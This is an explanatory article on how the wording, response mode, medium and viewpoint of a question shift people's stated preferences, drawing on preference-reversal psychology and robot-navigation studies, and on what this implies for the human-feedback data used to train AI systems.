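# Do people's stated preferences about machine behaviour change with the way it is shown or asked about, and what that does to human-feedback data

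## How human judgments become training data, and how consistency is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule for good behaviour but most people can recognise it, such as a helpful answer to a question or a considerate way for a robot to pass someone in a corridor. A person compares two behaviours and says which is better, and thousands of these judgments together shape how the system behaves.

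Training on human feedback assumes that people's answers reflect the behaviour they are judging. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose differently when an experimenter words the same options differently or asks for a different kind of answer. Annotators, the people who judge outputs for training or testing, now encounter machine behaviour as text, speech, video and virtual reality, and they answer with anything from a thumbs-up button to an eight-point scale. If the format changes their judgments, a system trained on those judgments learns partly from the format's effects.

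### From a comparison to a trained system

Usually the annotator sees a prompt and two answers, A and B. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which the annotator held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies. Anthropic's scale had eight points, an even number that rules out a tie, while a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. Some projects collect a separate rating for each answer, such as 1 to 5, and then create comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Robot motion is compared in much the same way. In *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot-arm movements, the annotator plays two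 videos side by side and clicks a button for the better one.

Developers then fit a reward model to the answers. This is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes in a behaviour and puts out one number, its score. Most reward models turn scores into predicted choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

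Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 0.55, the gap is 1.45. Then e to the power −1.45 is about 0.235, and 1 divided by 1.235 is about 0.81, so the model predicts that A will win 81 comparisons in 100. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

Fitting infers the scores from the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1.45, the penalty is 0.21 if the annotator picked A and 1.66 if the annotator picked B. The program adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. Each choice of A pushes the gap wider, and each choice of B pushes it narrower, about four times as hard when the gap is 1.45. If annotators pick A 81 times for every 19 times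 they pick B, the pushes cancel at that gap. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often people picked A, whatever led them to pick it.

The last step uses the reward model to train the system, which researchers call the policy. The system produces answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. No one reads most of these answers, so a fault in the labels can affect behaviour that no annotator saw.

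Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore seldom know what format developers used to collect a model's labels.

In 2026, labels also come from sources other than people. Many new teams skip human data and have an AI model compare responses instead. In mathematics, and wherever a program can check whether an answer followed an instruction, the label can be based on whether the answer is correct. The exact mix of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, name safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas where preference labels remain central.

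An AI judge can misjudge whether people prefer personalised answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. On the pairs where people had a strong preference, the language model GPT-5.2, as judge, matched their choice about 58% of the time. Always picking the answer without memory would have matched 55%. GPT-5.2 chose the personalised answer in 67% of cases, while people chose it in 45%.

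### What counts as a change of format

The Bradley-Terry formula has a term for each behaviour but none for the circumstances of the judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the standard pipeline assumes both that each person holds a preference about the outputs and that the labelling task captures it. Together, these assumptions imply that the answer depends on the behaviour and not on how it is shown or asked about, and an experiment can test this.

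Practitioners know that this is at best an approximation. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a set of lecture slides, includes among the method's weak points that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. People may also form a preference while answering. Yet Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, with little research on how subtle changes affect users. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

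Presentation format covers several things that an experimenter can vary separately.

- Wording: a doctor can describe one treatment by its 90% survival rate or its 10% mortality rate, and the two descriptions lead to different choices. Psychologists call this a framing effect.
- Response mode: the question may call for a choice, a ranking, a rating or a price.
- Medium: the behaviour may arrive as text, speech, video or a physical robot in the room.
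- Viewpoint: a delivery robot's detour looks different from above than it does to a pedestrian in its path.
- Immersion: a virtual-reality headset surrounds the viewer and responds to head and body movement, and a flat video does neither.

Experiments often change more than one of these at once. Someone who switches from an overhead diagram to a headset gets a new viewpoint, more immersion and probably a longer look at the robot, so if their answer changes, it is hard to know which of these caused it. Some changes of medium also add information. A listener hears a tone of voice that is missing from the transcript. If the listener then prefers the other answer, the two behaviours differed in a way that the transcript didn't show, so it would be odd to call the changed preference an error.

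The formula helps identify which changes would affect training. Suppose virtual reality makes every robot look more threatening and takes one point off every score. The gaps between scores stay the same, so the choices do too, although ratings of single robots would fall. A format that takes a point off only fast robots will change some gaps, and may put B ahead of A where A had led. A small or blurry video might keep the scores in the same order but shrink the gaps, so that people's choices move closer to chance.

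### Why agreement between formats needs a baseline

Test-retest agreement is the share of comparisons on which a person gives the same answer to the same question in the same format on a second occasion. People change some of their answers even when the format stays the same, so this measure is the baseline for judging whether a change of format has an effect. Suppose that the same people make the same comparisons once as text and once as speech, and pick the same side 69% of the time. If their test-retest agreement is also about 69%, the format may have had no effect, even though nearly a third of the answers changed.

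Take a person who steadily favours A but does not always pick it. On each occasion this person picks A with probability p, and one occasion has no influence on the next. The two answers agree if the person picks A twice, which has probability p × p, or B twice, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

test-retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.81 this is 0.656 + 0.036, or about 69%. That is the p of the worked example, with its gap of 1.45, and nothing about the person's preference has changed between the two occasions. The relation is steep in the middle of the range:

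| Gap between scores | Chance of picking the favoured option (p) | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 58% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 82% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 98% |

Agreement of 69% between text and speech could therefore come from noisy people who are unaffected by the format, or from perfectly consistent people, 31% of whom reverse their choice when they hear the answers instead of reading them. A retest within one format can distinguish the two groups. If a person picks A with probability p in one format and q in the other, expected agreement between the formats is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A full reversal of equal firmness, from 0.81 to 0.19, gives 31%. When people must choose a side, noise alone never takes expected agreement below 50%, so a result well under half is evidence of reversal even without a retest.

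An experiment on AI models instead of people shows how a plain repeat helps separate the effect of image position from ordinary inconsistency. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, chose between images of street scenes that contained a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. When shown the same pair again unchanged, they chose the same image 81% and 82% of the time. When the left and right images were swapped, the figures fell to 74% and 75%. The swap therefore reduced consistency by about 7 points, but without the plain repeat one would have attributed a drop of about 25 points to it. Where the models had a clear favourite, as with the delivery robot against the humanoid, the swap made almost no difference.

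The simple formula assumes that p is the same for every comparison. Real datasets mix easy comparisons with hard ones, which makes agreement higher than the average p would suggest, by twice the variance of p. The formula also assumes that repeated answers are independent. A person who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which raises agreement, while a real change of mind lowers it. High agreement also doesn't prove that a label is good. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be very consistent about a quality that the developers did not mean to measure.

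How much an experiment needs a retest depends on whether each person sees every format (a within-subjects design) or only one (a between-subjects design). *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), a study of how a robot can show through movement that it cannot do a task, combined the two designs. All 60 participants rated both a motion that the robot attempted once and the same motion attempted three times, but each participant saw only one type of task.

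A within-subjects design reveals who switched answers between formats. The earlier viewing may influence the later one, so experimenters vary the order. The design can also partly substitute for a retest. If someone chooses A with probability p at each viewing, noise alone gives a switch in either direction the same probability, p(1 − p). Noise should therefore produce about as many switches from A to B as from B to A, so a lopsided split suggests an effect of the format (or of the order, if the experimenters failed to vary it).

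Between-subjects designs avoid memory effects because each person sees only one format. If people are randomly assigned to two large groups, and 70% pick A in text while 50% pick A in speech, the format affected their choices, and no retest is needed to establish that. However, the format may only have made people less sure. The design also doesn't show how many individuals would have switched. In this example, at least 20% would have, and possibly many more if switches in opposite directions cancelled out.

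### Measured retest agreement

Published retests of preference labels are scarce, because one person rarely judges the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one for recent language models. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. If a person's preferences are stable but their choices are noisy, 68% agreement corresponds to a probability p of 0.80 that they choose the answer they prefer each time.

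The sample is small, so sampling error is roughly 11 points either way, which would put the true figure between 57% and 79%. The real uncertainty is wider because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. Strong preferences were more repeatable than slight ones, as expected, but the 15-point difference has an error of about 22 points.

The 32% mismatch rate is also harder to interpret because the five-point answer scale had "about the same" as its midpoint. All 75 first answers favoured one side, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The 24 mismatches therefore include both reversals and moves to the midpoint. In the main dataset, 148 of the 821 judgments were ties. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the repeated answers would be ties, more than half of the mismatches, and the reversal rate would be much lower than 32%. People who had already chosen a side would probably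 call fewer ties, so 13 or 14 is a high estimate.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes its reward model, which predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. That comparison understates how much the model could improve. A predictor that always named the person's favoured option would be right with probability p, the chance that the person chooses that option. This is higher than the person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers, unless they choose at random or always choose the same option, in which case the two are equal. If every choice had been forced, a retest figure of 73.9% would allow a prediction accuracy of up to 85%.

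In *FARPLS*, which collected preferences about robot motion, 21 people each labelled 115 pairs of pick-and-place videos in a plain interface. Ten of the pairs were repeats, and people's answers to them were 79% consistent. Consistency was 89% among another 21 people, whose interface added key moments, charts of unusual features and messages about their consistency. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0046), but the software also selected pairs differently for the assisted group, so the display may not explain all of it. Labellers could again choose a tie. The plain group spent about 22 minutes labelling in a single session, so memory may well have made their answers more consistent than they would have been after a three-day gap.

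Explicit criteria seem to make raters more consistent. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters who chose between machine outputs using written guidelines were 90.5% consistent with themselves, though their task was closer to checking outputs against criteria than to expressing a preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes tying annotators' pay to their agreement with themselves on duplicate items. Differences of opinion between annotators would then not affect pay, but people would also be paid for remembering their earlier answers.

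In the longest retests, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants made their own more frequent choice about 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86 to 88% on controversial ones. These percentages estimate p rather than agreement between two occasions, and they slightly overstate consistency because even someone answering at random will usually choose one patient more often. After allowing for differences between people, agreement between two occasions on the controversial pairs is roughly 80 to 83%.

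Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. By the formula, that implies agreement of about 68 to 89%, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between people. Both kidney studies shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features at each repeat, to keep participants from recognising the pairs. Their figures therefore include any effect of position, and a strict same-format retest might show higher agreement.

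Haste explains little of this inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one controversial pair. A confirmation window let participants undo a mistake, but they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On controversial pairs, people whose estimated scores for the two patients were close gave less stable answers, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

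Some of the change, however, was in the preferences themselves rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and each person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some participants had begun to rely on fewer of the patients' features. For people like these, p itself drifts, so an experimenter who shows a text today and a video next week will mistake the drift for an effect of the medium unless the retest also leaves a week between sessions.

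## Choosing a bet and pricing it: preference reversals in psychology

Gambles suit research on response mode because a bet has only a few attributes and everyone sees the same numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each bet by itself. One of their pairs was:

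- Safer bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the safer bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should choose it and also ask more money to give it up than they would for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to choose the safer bet but not ask more for it. In earlier work they had found that choices depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amounts of money.

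### The experiments of 1971

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each of several imaginary pairs, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to each bet. They chose the safer bet 51% of the time, yet put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Participants in a second experiment named buying prices, and those in a third played the bets for money.

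| | Selling prices, imaginary (173 people) | Buying prices, imaginary (66 people) | Selling prices, real money (14 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bet favoured both times | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| Share of safer-bet choices that reversed | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Share of long-shot choices that reversed | 6% | 27% | 11% |

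Noise alone could produce 54% agreement, so the evidence is that the reversals went mostly one way. In the first experiment, reversals towards the long shot outnumbered those towards the safer bet by about 14 to 1.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this formally. Suppose a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, makes a mistake in choosing with probability r, and puts the two prices in the wrong order with probability s. Then:

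chance of choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

chance of the opposite reversal = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Solving for p from the observed proportions in the first experiment requires p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, but for any probability it is at most 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two formulas are equal and reversals should split evenly. A statistical test rejected an even split in all three experiments. The test overstates the certainty because it treats every answer as independent, although each person gave several. The imbalance also appears when counting people instead of answers. Even with buying prices, where it was weakest, 46 of 66 people had a higher rate of the predicted reversal than of its opposite.

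The students also reported fairly strong preferences between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong), those who chose the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they did not.

The experiment with buying prices used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features of a bet affected choices and which affected prices. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two possible wins correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher and −0.03 with the number who chose the safer bet. Random error could hardly produce a pattern in which losses shift choices and wins shift prices.

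In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to make people answer carefully. Each of the 14 students chose between the bets in every pair three times, hearing his earlier answers before the last round, and then set selling prices in the same way. A roulette wheel produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer; if it was lower, the student played the bet. Under this rule, a student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price could make him turn down a good offer and a lower one could make him accept a bad one.

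In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, the student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His preference was consistent within choosing and within pricing and conflicted only between the two, although the reminders probably helped keep his answers steady.

Such a person can lose points without playing a bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet, which he says he prefers, and buys the safer bet back for 400. He is 150 points poorer, and the trades can start again. Economists call this a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that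 both answers reflected how they felt.

Students and casino gamblers both showed the effect. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals on bets with negative as well as positive expected value. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of the research, gives one of the casino pairs. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 88% put the higher selling price on the long shot. The figure was 87% among those who had chosen the safer bet, so knowing a gambler's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet he or she would price higher.

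### Economists try to remove the effect

Economists assume that people rank their options in a single order, and that choices and prices both reveal it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' result as far as economics was concerned. They listed thirteen possible explanations that would make it irrelevant to economic theory. For example, people might not bother to think when nothing is at stake, or they might be indifferent between the bets and have no way to say so. They might also ask high prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

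Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, allowed them to declare indifference, varied the order of the tasks and checked for bargaining, but the reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safer bet, about 56% of answers reversed without incentives and about 70% with them. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that money made the inconsistency worse, because the rate can rise simply when fewer people choose the safer bet.

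Other researchers raised the stakes. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) increased the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more than the other, and still found many reversals. Reilly (1982) put the cash on the desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses, and reversals became somewhat rarer.

A subtler objection was that the way participants were paid could distort the prices they stated. Experimenters often play out only one decision, picked at random, which turns the whole session into one large gamble. Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987) showed that a person with transitive preferences might then state a price that differs from what the bet is worth to him, if he violates another axiom of the standard theory. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, avoided this problem by using the stated prices only to rank the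 bets, so that a participant played whichever bet he had priced higher. They found reversals as common as before.

More recent work has confirmed the pattern but attributes more of it to noise. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) replicated the standard result and timed the choices. People took longer over choices that their prices later contradicted. Long decision times usually indicate a weak preference, which fits badly with the strong preferences that the students reported in 1971. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain their data by proposing that people evaluate bets imprecisely and also overprice long shots. Imprecision can produce reversals in either direction, but overpricing makes one direction much more common.

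### Why choosing and pricing disagree

The original explanation was that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win, $16 for the long shot above, and lowering it to account for the poor odds and the possible loss. They usually lower it too little. The safer bet needs hardly any adjustment, so its price comes out about right. In the first experiment of 1971, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below for safer bets. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the chances and the prizes directly.

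Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed a more general mechanism: the weight that a person gives to each attribute depends on the response mode. In its simplest form, with w as the weight on the first attribute,

value = w × (score on the first attribute) + (1 − w) × (score on the second)

In this example, the first attribute is the chance of winning and the second is the size of the prize. The safer bet scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and the long shot scores 0.3 and 0.9. If w is 0.6 when people choose, the safer bet has a value of 0.62 and the long shot 0.54. If w falls to 0.4 when they set prices, the values are 0.48 and 0.66, so the order reverses even though the bets' scores have not changed.

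In their best-known test, participants compared two road-safety programmes rather than bets. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took X. Other participants saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good, a task called matching. Someone who answers that X should cost $30 million implies that Y is better when X costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured X. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more important attribute, here lives, counts for more in choice than in matching. They called this the prominence effect and suggested that it occurs because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason for a choice, whereas matching requires people to work out how many dollars to trade for each life.

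The prominence effect has held up in a large recent test. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked 1,348 people to act as policymakers. Some were from a general sample of Swedes and others were international experts on priority setting. Participants first adjusted pairs of medical treatments until they considered them equally good, and then chose between them. If the matching had captured their preferences, their choices should have split roughly evenly between the treatment that was better for health and the cheaper one. Instead, the general sample chose the treatment that was better for health 92% of the time, and the experts did so nearly as often, at 84%.

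Ratings seem to give results between those of choosing and pricing. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the prominent attribute most often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred one option, less often when rating, and least often when matching or stating money values. This is relevant to AI feedback, which uses both ratings and choices.

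Prices are also subject to what Slovic and others call scale compatibility. People give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer, so when they state a price in dollars, they give extra weight to the dollar amounts. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Removing the match in units eliminated less than half of the reversals, so something else, perhaps prominence, must account for the rest.

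Economists suggested another explanation, that people might price bets correctly but choose in circles. They might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of cash, and that cash to the safer bet. Such choices are intransitive, and they would produce reversals even if the response mode had no effect. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell the two explanations apart. Say someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter picks a sum between the two prices, such as $5, and looks at which the person chose when that sum was offered against each bet.

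| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | The choices go in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | The person overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The person underpriced the safer bet |
| $5 | Safer bet | The person did both |

If a person asks $6 for the long shot but would rather have $5 than play it, his price contradicts his choice. Between 40 and 50% of responses were reversals. Only 10% of those reversals were circular, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices. Slovic points out that this does not establish that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

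The same group also found reversals when the payments involved no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. The cause of these reversals is disputed. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* found similar levels of reversal, even after allowing for variability in people's answers, but it also found substantial circularity in their choices (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A). Participants also priced both payments higher than their choices implied, and overpriced one more than the other.

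Not everyone accepts that the weights are what changes. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared buying prices with ratings of attractiveness and found that the two measures put the bets in different orders. The data did not fit contingent weighting. They argued that the response mode changes the rule people use to combine probability and money, so that people roughly multiply the two to set a price and add them to give a rating. In each account the question alters the calculation, but a researcher who wanted to convert prices into choices would need to know which account is right.

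### The same facts in other words

These experiments varied the kind of answer people had to give, whereas Tversky and Kahneman (1981) varied only the description of the options. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, and that programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, and that programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

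A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, but in the second only 22% did. Each person saw only one version, so the 50-point gap means that at least half would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. When outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people for certain feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the sure programme. When outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call the preference for the sure option risk aversion, and give the example of taking $800 for certain over an 85% chance of $1,000,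 which is worth $850 on average.

The effect is real but probably smaller than first reported. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The standardised effect was about 0.6, compared with 1.1 in the original. That corresponds to a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found.

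The two versions also may not state the same facts. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and the sentence leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Mandel (2014) found that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) clarified the wording and still found an effect. If Mandel is right, some participants were responding sensibly to what they took the sentence to mean, and the effect would be evidence of ambiguous wording more than of unstable values.

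### Judging one thing alone or two together

Preferences can also reverse depending on whether people see the options together or see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked what people would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Those who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, an average of $24 against $20 for the torn one.

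Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can tell that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries starts to matter once people can compare it with another dictionary's. Hsee tested this in another experiment with CD players, where the hard-to-judge attribute was sound distortion, given as a percentage. When Hsee told participants the best and worst figures on the market, they could evaluate the distortion of a single player, and the reversal disappeared.

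Joint and separate evaluation therefore don't give people quite the same information, because seeing the second dictionary teaches the buyer something about the first. A buyer who then changes their valuation may be using what they learned, so the change need not reflect a bias. Hsee's result differs in this respect from the bets, where everyone knew what a 33% chance of $16 was. In Hsee's terms, rating a single language-model answer is a separate evaluation, and choosing between two answers is a joint one.

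But sometimes the separate judgment is clearly the worse one. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) discusses Hsee's experiment with two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken, which left 31 intact. People who saw both sets valued the larger one slightly more, at $32 compared with $30. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. They apparently judged the typical condition of the pieces and neglected their number. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated several of Hsee's studies of this kind with about 400 people and described the replication as mostly successful.

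### Constructed or discovered preferences

If a person's answer depends on the question, it is unclear which answer, if any, expresses what the person wants. Slovic argues that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one while answering. They may start from a number in the problem and adjust it, pick the option that is best on the most important attribute, or look for a reason they could defend. Each way of asking encourages some of these strategies over others. Slovic limits the claim to options that are complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgery and environmental policies.

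Participants' comments in 1971 support this. One student explained that he priced bets differently from how he chose between them, called these "two different models", and saw no reason to change either. Environmental economists have met the same difficulty when asking the public to put a price on nature. In Irwin and colleagues (1993), 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but gave the computer upgrade the higher cash value. People have a good idea of what computers cost, but cleaner air isn't something they can buy in a shop.

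Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, took the opposite view. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. In his view, first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and experiments that stop there record confusion. Plott had failed to remove reversals by offering money in 1979, so the hypothesis emphasizes experience instead.

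Its best evidence comes from experimental markets. Chu and Chu (1990) actually put people through the money pump, and reversals soon vanished. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) compared market and non-market settings while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. In one type of auction, the usual imbalance was present in the first round but gone by the fifth. Slovic accepts that these experiments eradicated reversals, though Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. Feedback seems to matter more than repetition alone. When 62 people made a series of risky choices, those who saw the result of each gamble immediately came to give probabilities more proportionate weight, while those who had to wait did not. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which choices became more consistent as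 people gained experience, but call the evidence as a whole mixed.

However, consistency after practice is compatible with both views. A person whose two answers conflict loses money to a money pump, and can stop the losses by changing either answer, whether or not it was the wrong one. An auction also shows people what others are willing to pay. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that participants' bids drifted towards the prices of earlier rounds, which suggests that a market can change people's valuations as well as reveal them. To favour Plott's view, an experiment would have to train people in different ways and find that a person ends up with the same preference whichever training they receive. Some decisions also allow no practice. A patient usually chooses an operation once, and never learns how the alternative would have turned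 out.

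## A robot's route seen in virtual reality, from above and in first-person video

A robot's route looks different depending on where the viewer stands and what the display leaves out. A detour is easy to see from above, while a person standing in the room may notice mainly how close the robot comes. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change which of two routes people prefer, and then trained robots on the answers.

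They simulated a small wheeled robot crossing an open space that contained boxes and one person standing still. To produce pairs of routes worth comparing, they trained four navigation policies together and encouraged them to behave differently from one another. Two of the four then drove from the same start to the same goal. After discarding routes that hit something or crossed themselves, the researchers had 500 pairs, from which each participant received 25. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs in three interfaces:

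- Virtual reality: a headset put the participant where the simulated person stood, free to look around.
- First-person video: a flat video showed the scene from the same spot, with the camera turning to follow the robot.
- Overhead video: a flat video showed the whole route from above, with a wooden mannequin as the person.

The two routes played one after the other, and the participant had to pick one, with no ties or replays. The order of the interfaces, and of the pairs within each interface, varied between people. The 31 participants each compared 25 pairs in each of the three interfaces, giving 2,325 answers, in sessions of about an hour.

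Virtual reality and first-person video share a viewpoint, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of immersion. The two videos differ mainly in viewpoint, while virtual reality and overhead video differ in both viewpoint and immersion.

### How often the answers agreed

| Interfaces compared | Same route chosen | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Spread expected from chance alone |
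|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and overhead video | 69.2% | 9.6 points | 9.2 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points | 9.3 points |
| Overhead and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points | 9.4 points |

de Heuvel and colleagues concluded that preferences change with the interface, and that developers should therefore keep to one interface when they collect or merge preference data. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so the share of the changes that is due to ordinary wavering is unknown. Wavering alone can produce agreement of 69%.

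Baselines from other experiments can't establish whether the interface changed people's preferences, because people repeated their answers at different rates in those experiments. People who labelled videos of robot arms in *FARPLS* repeated 79% of their answers. If that rate applied to these routes, the change of interface would have reversed a preference on about one pair in six. People who judged language-model answers three days apart repeated 68%, and at that rate, ordinary inconsistency would explain all the changed preferences. Repeating ten pairs per person, as in *FARPLS*, would have given a baseline for the same people and routes.

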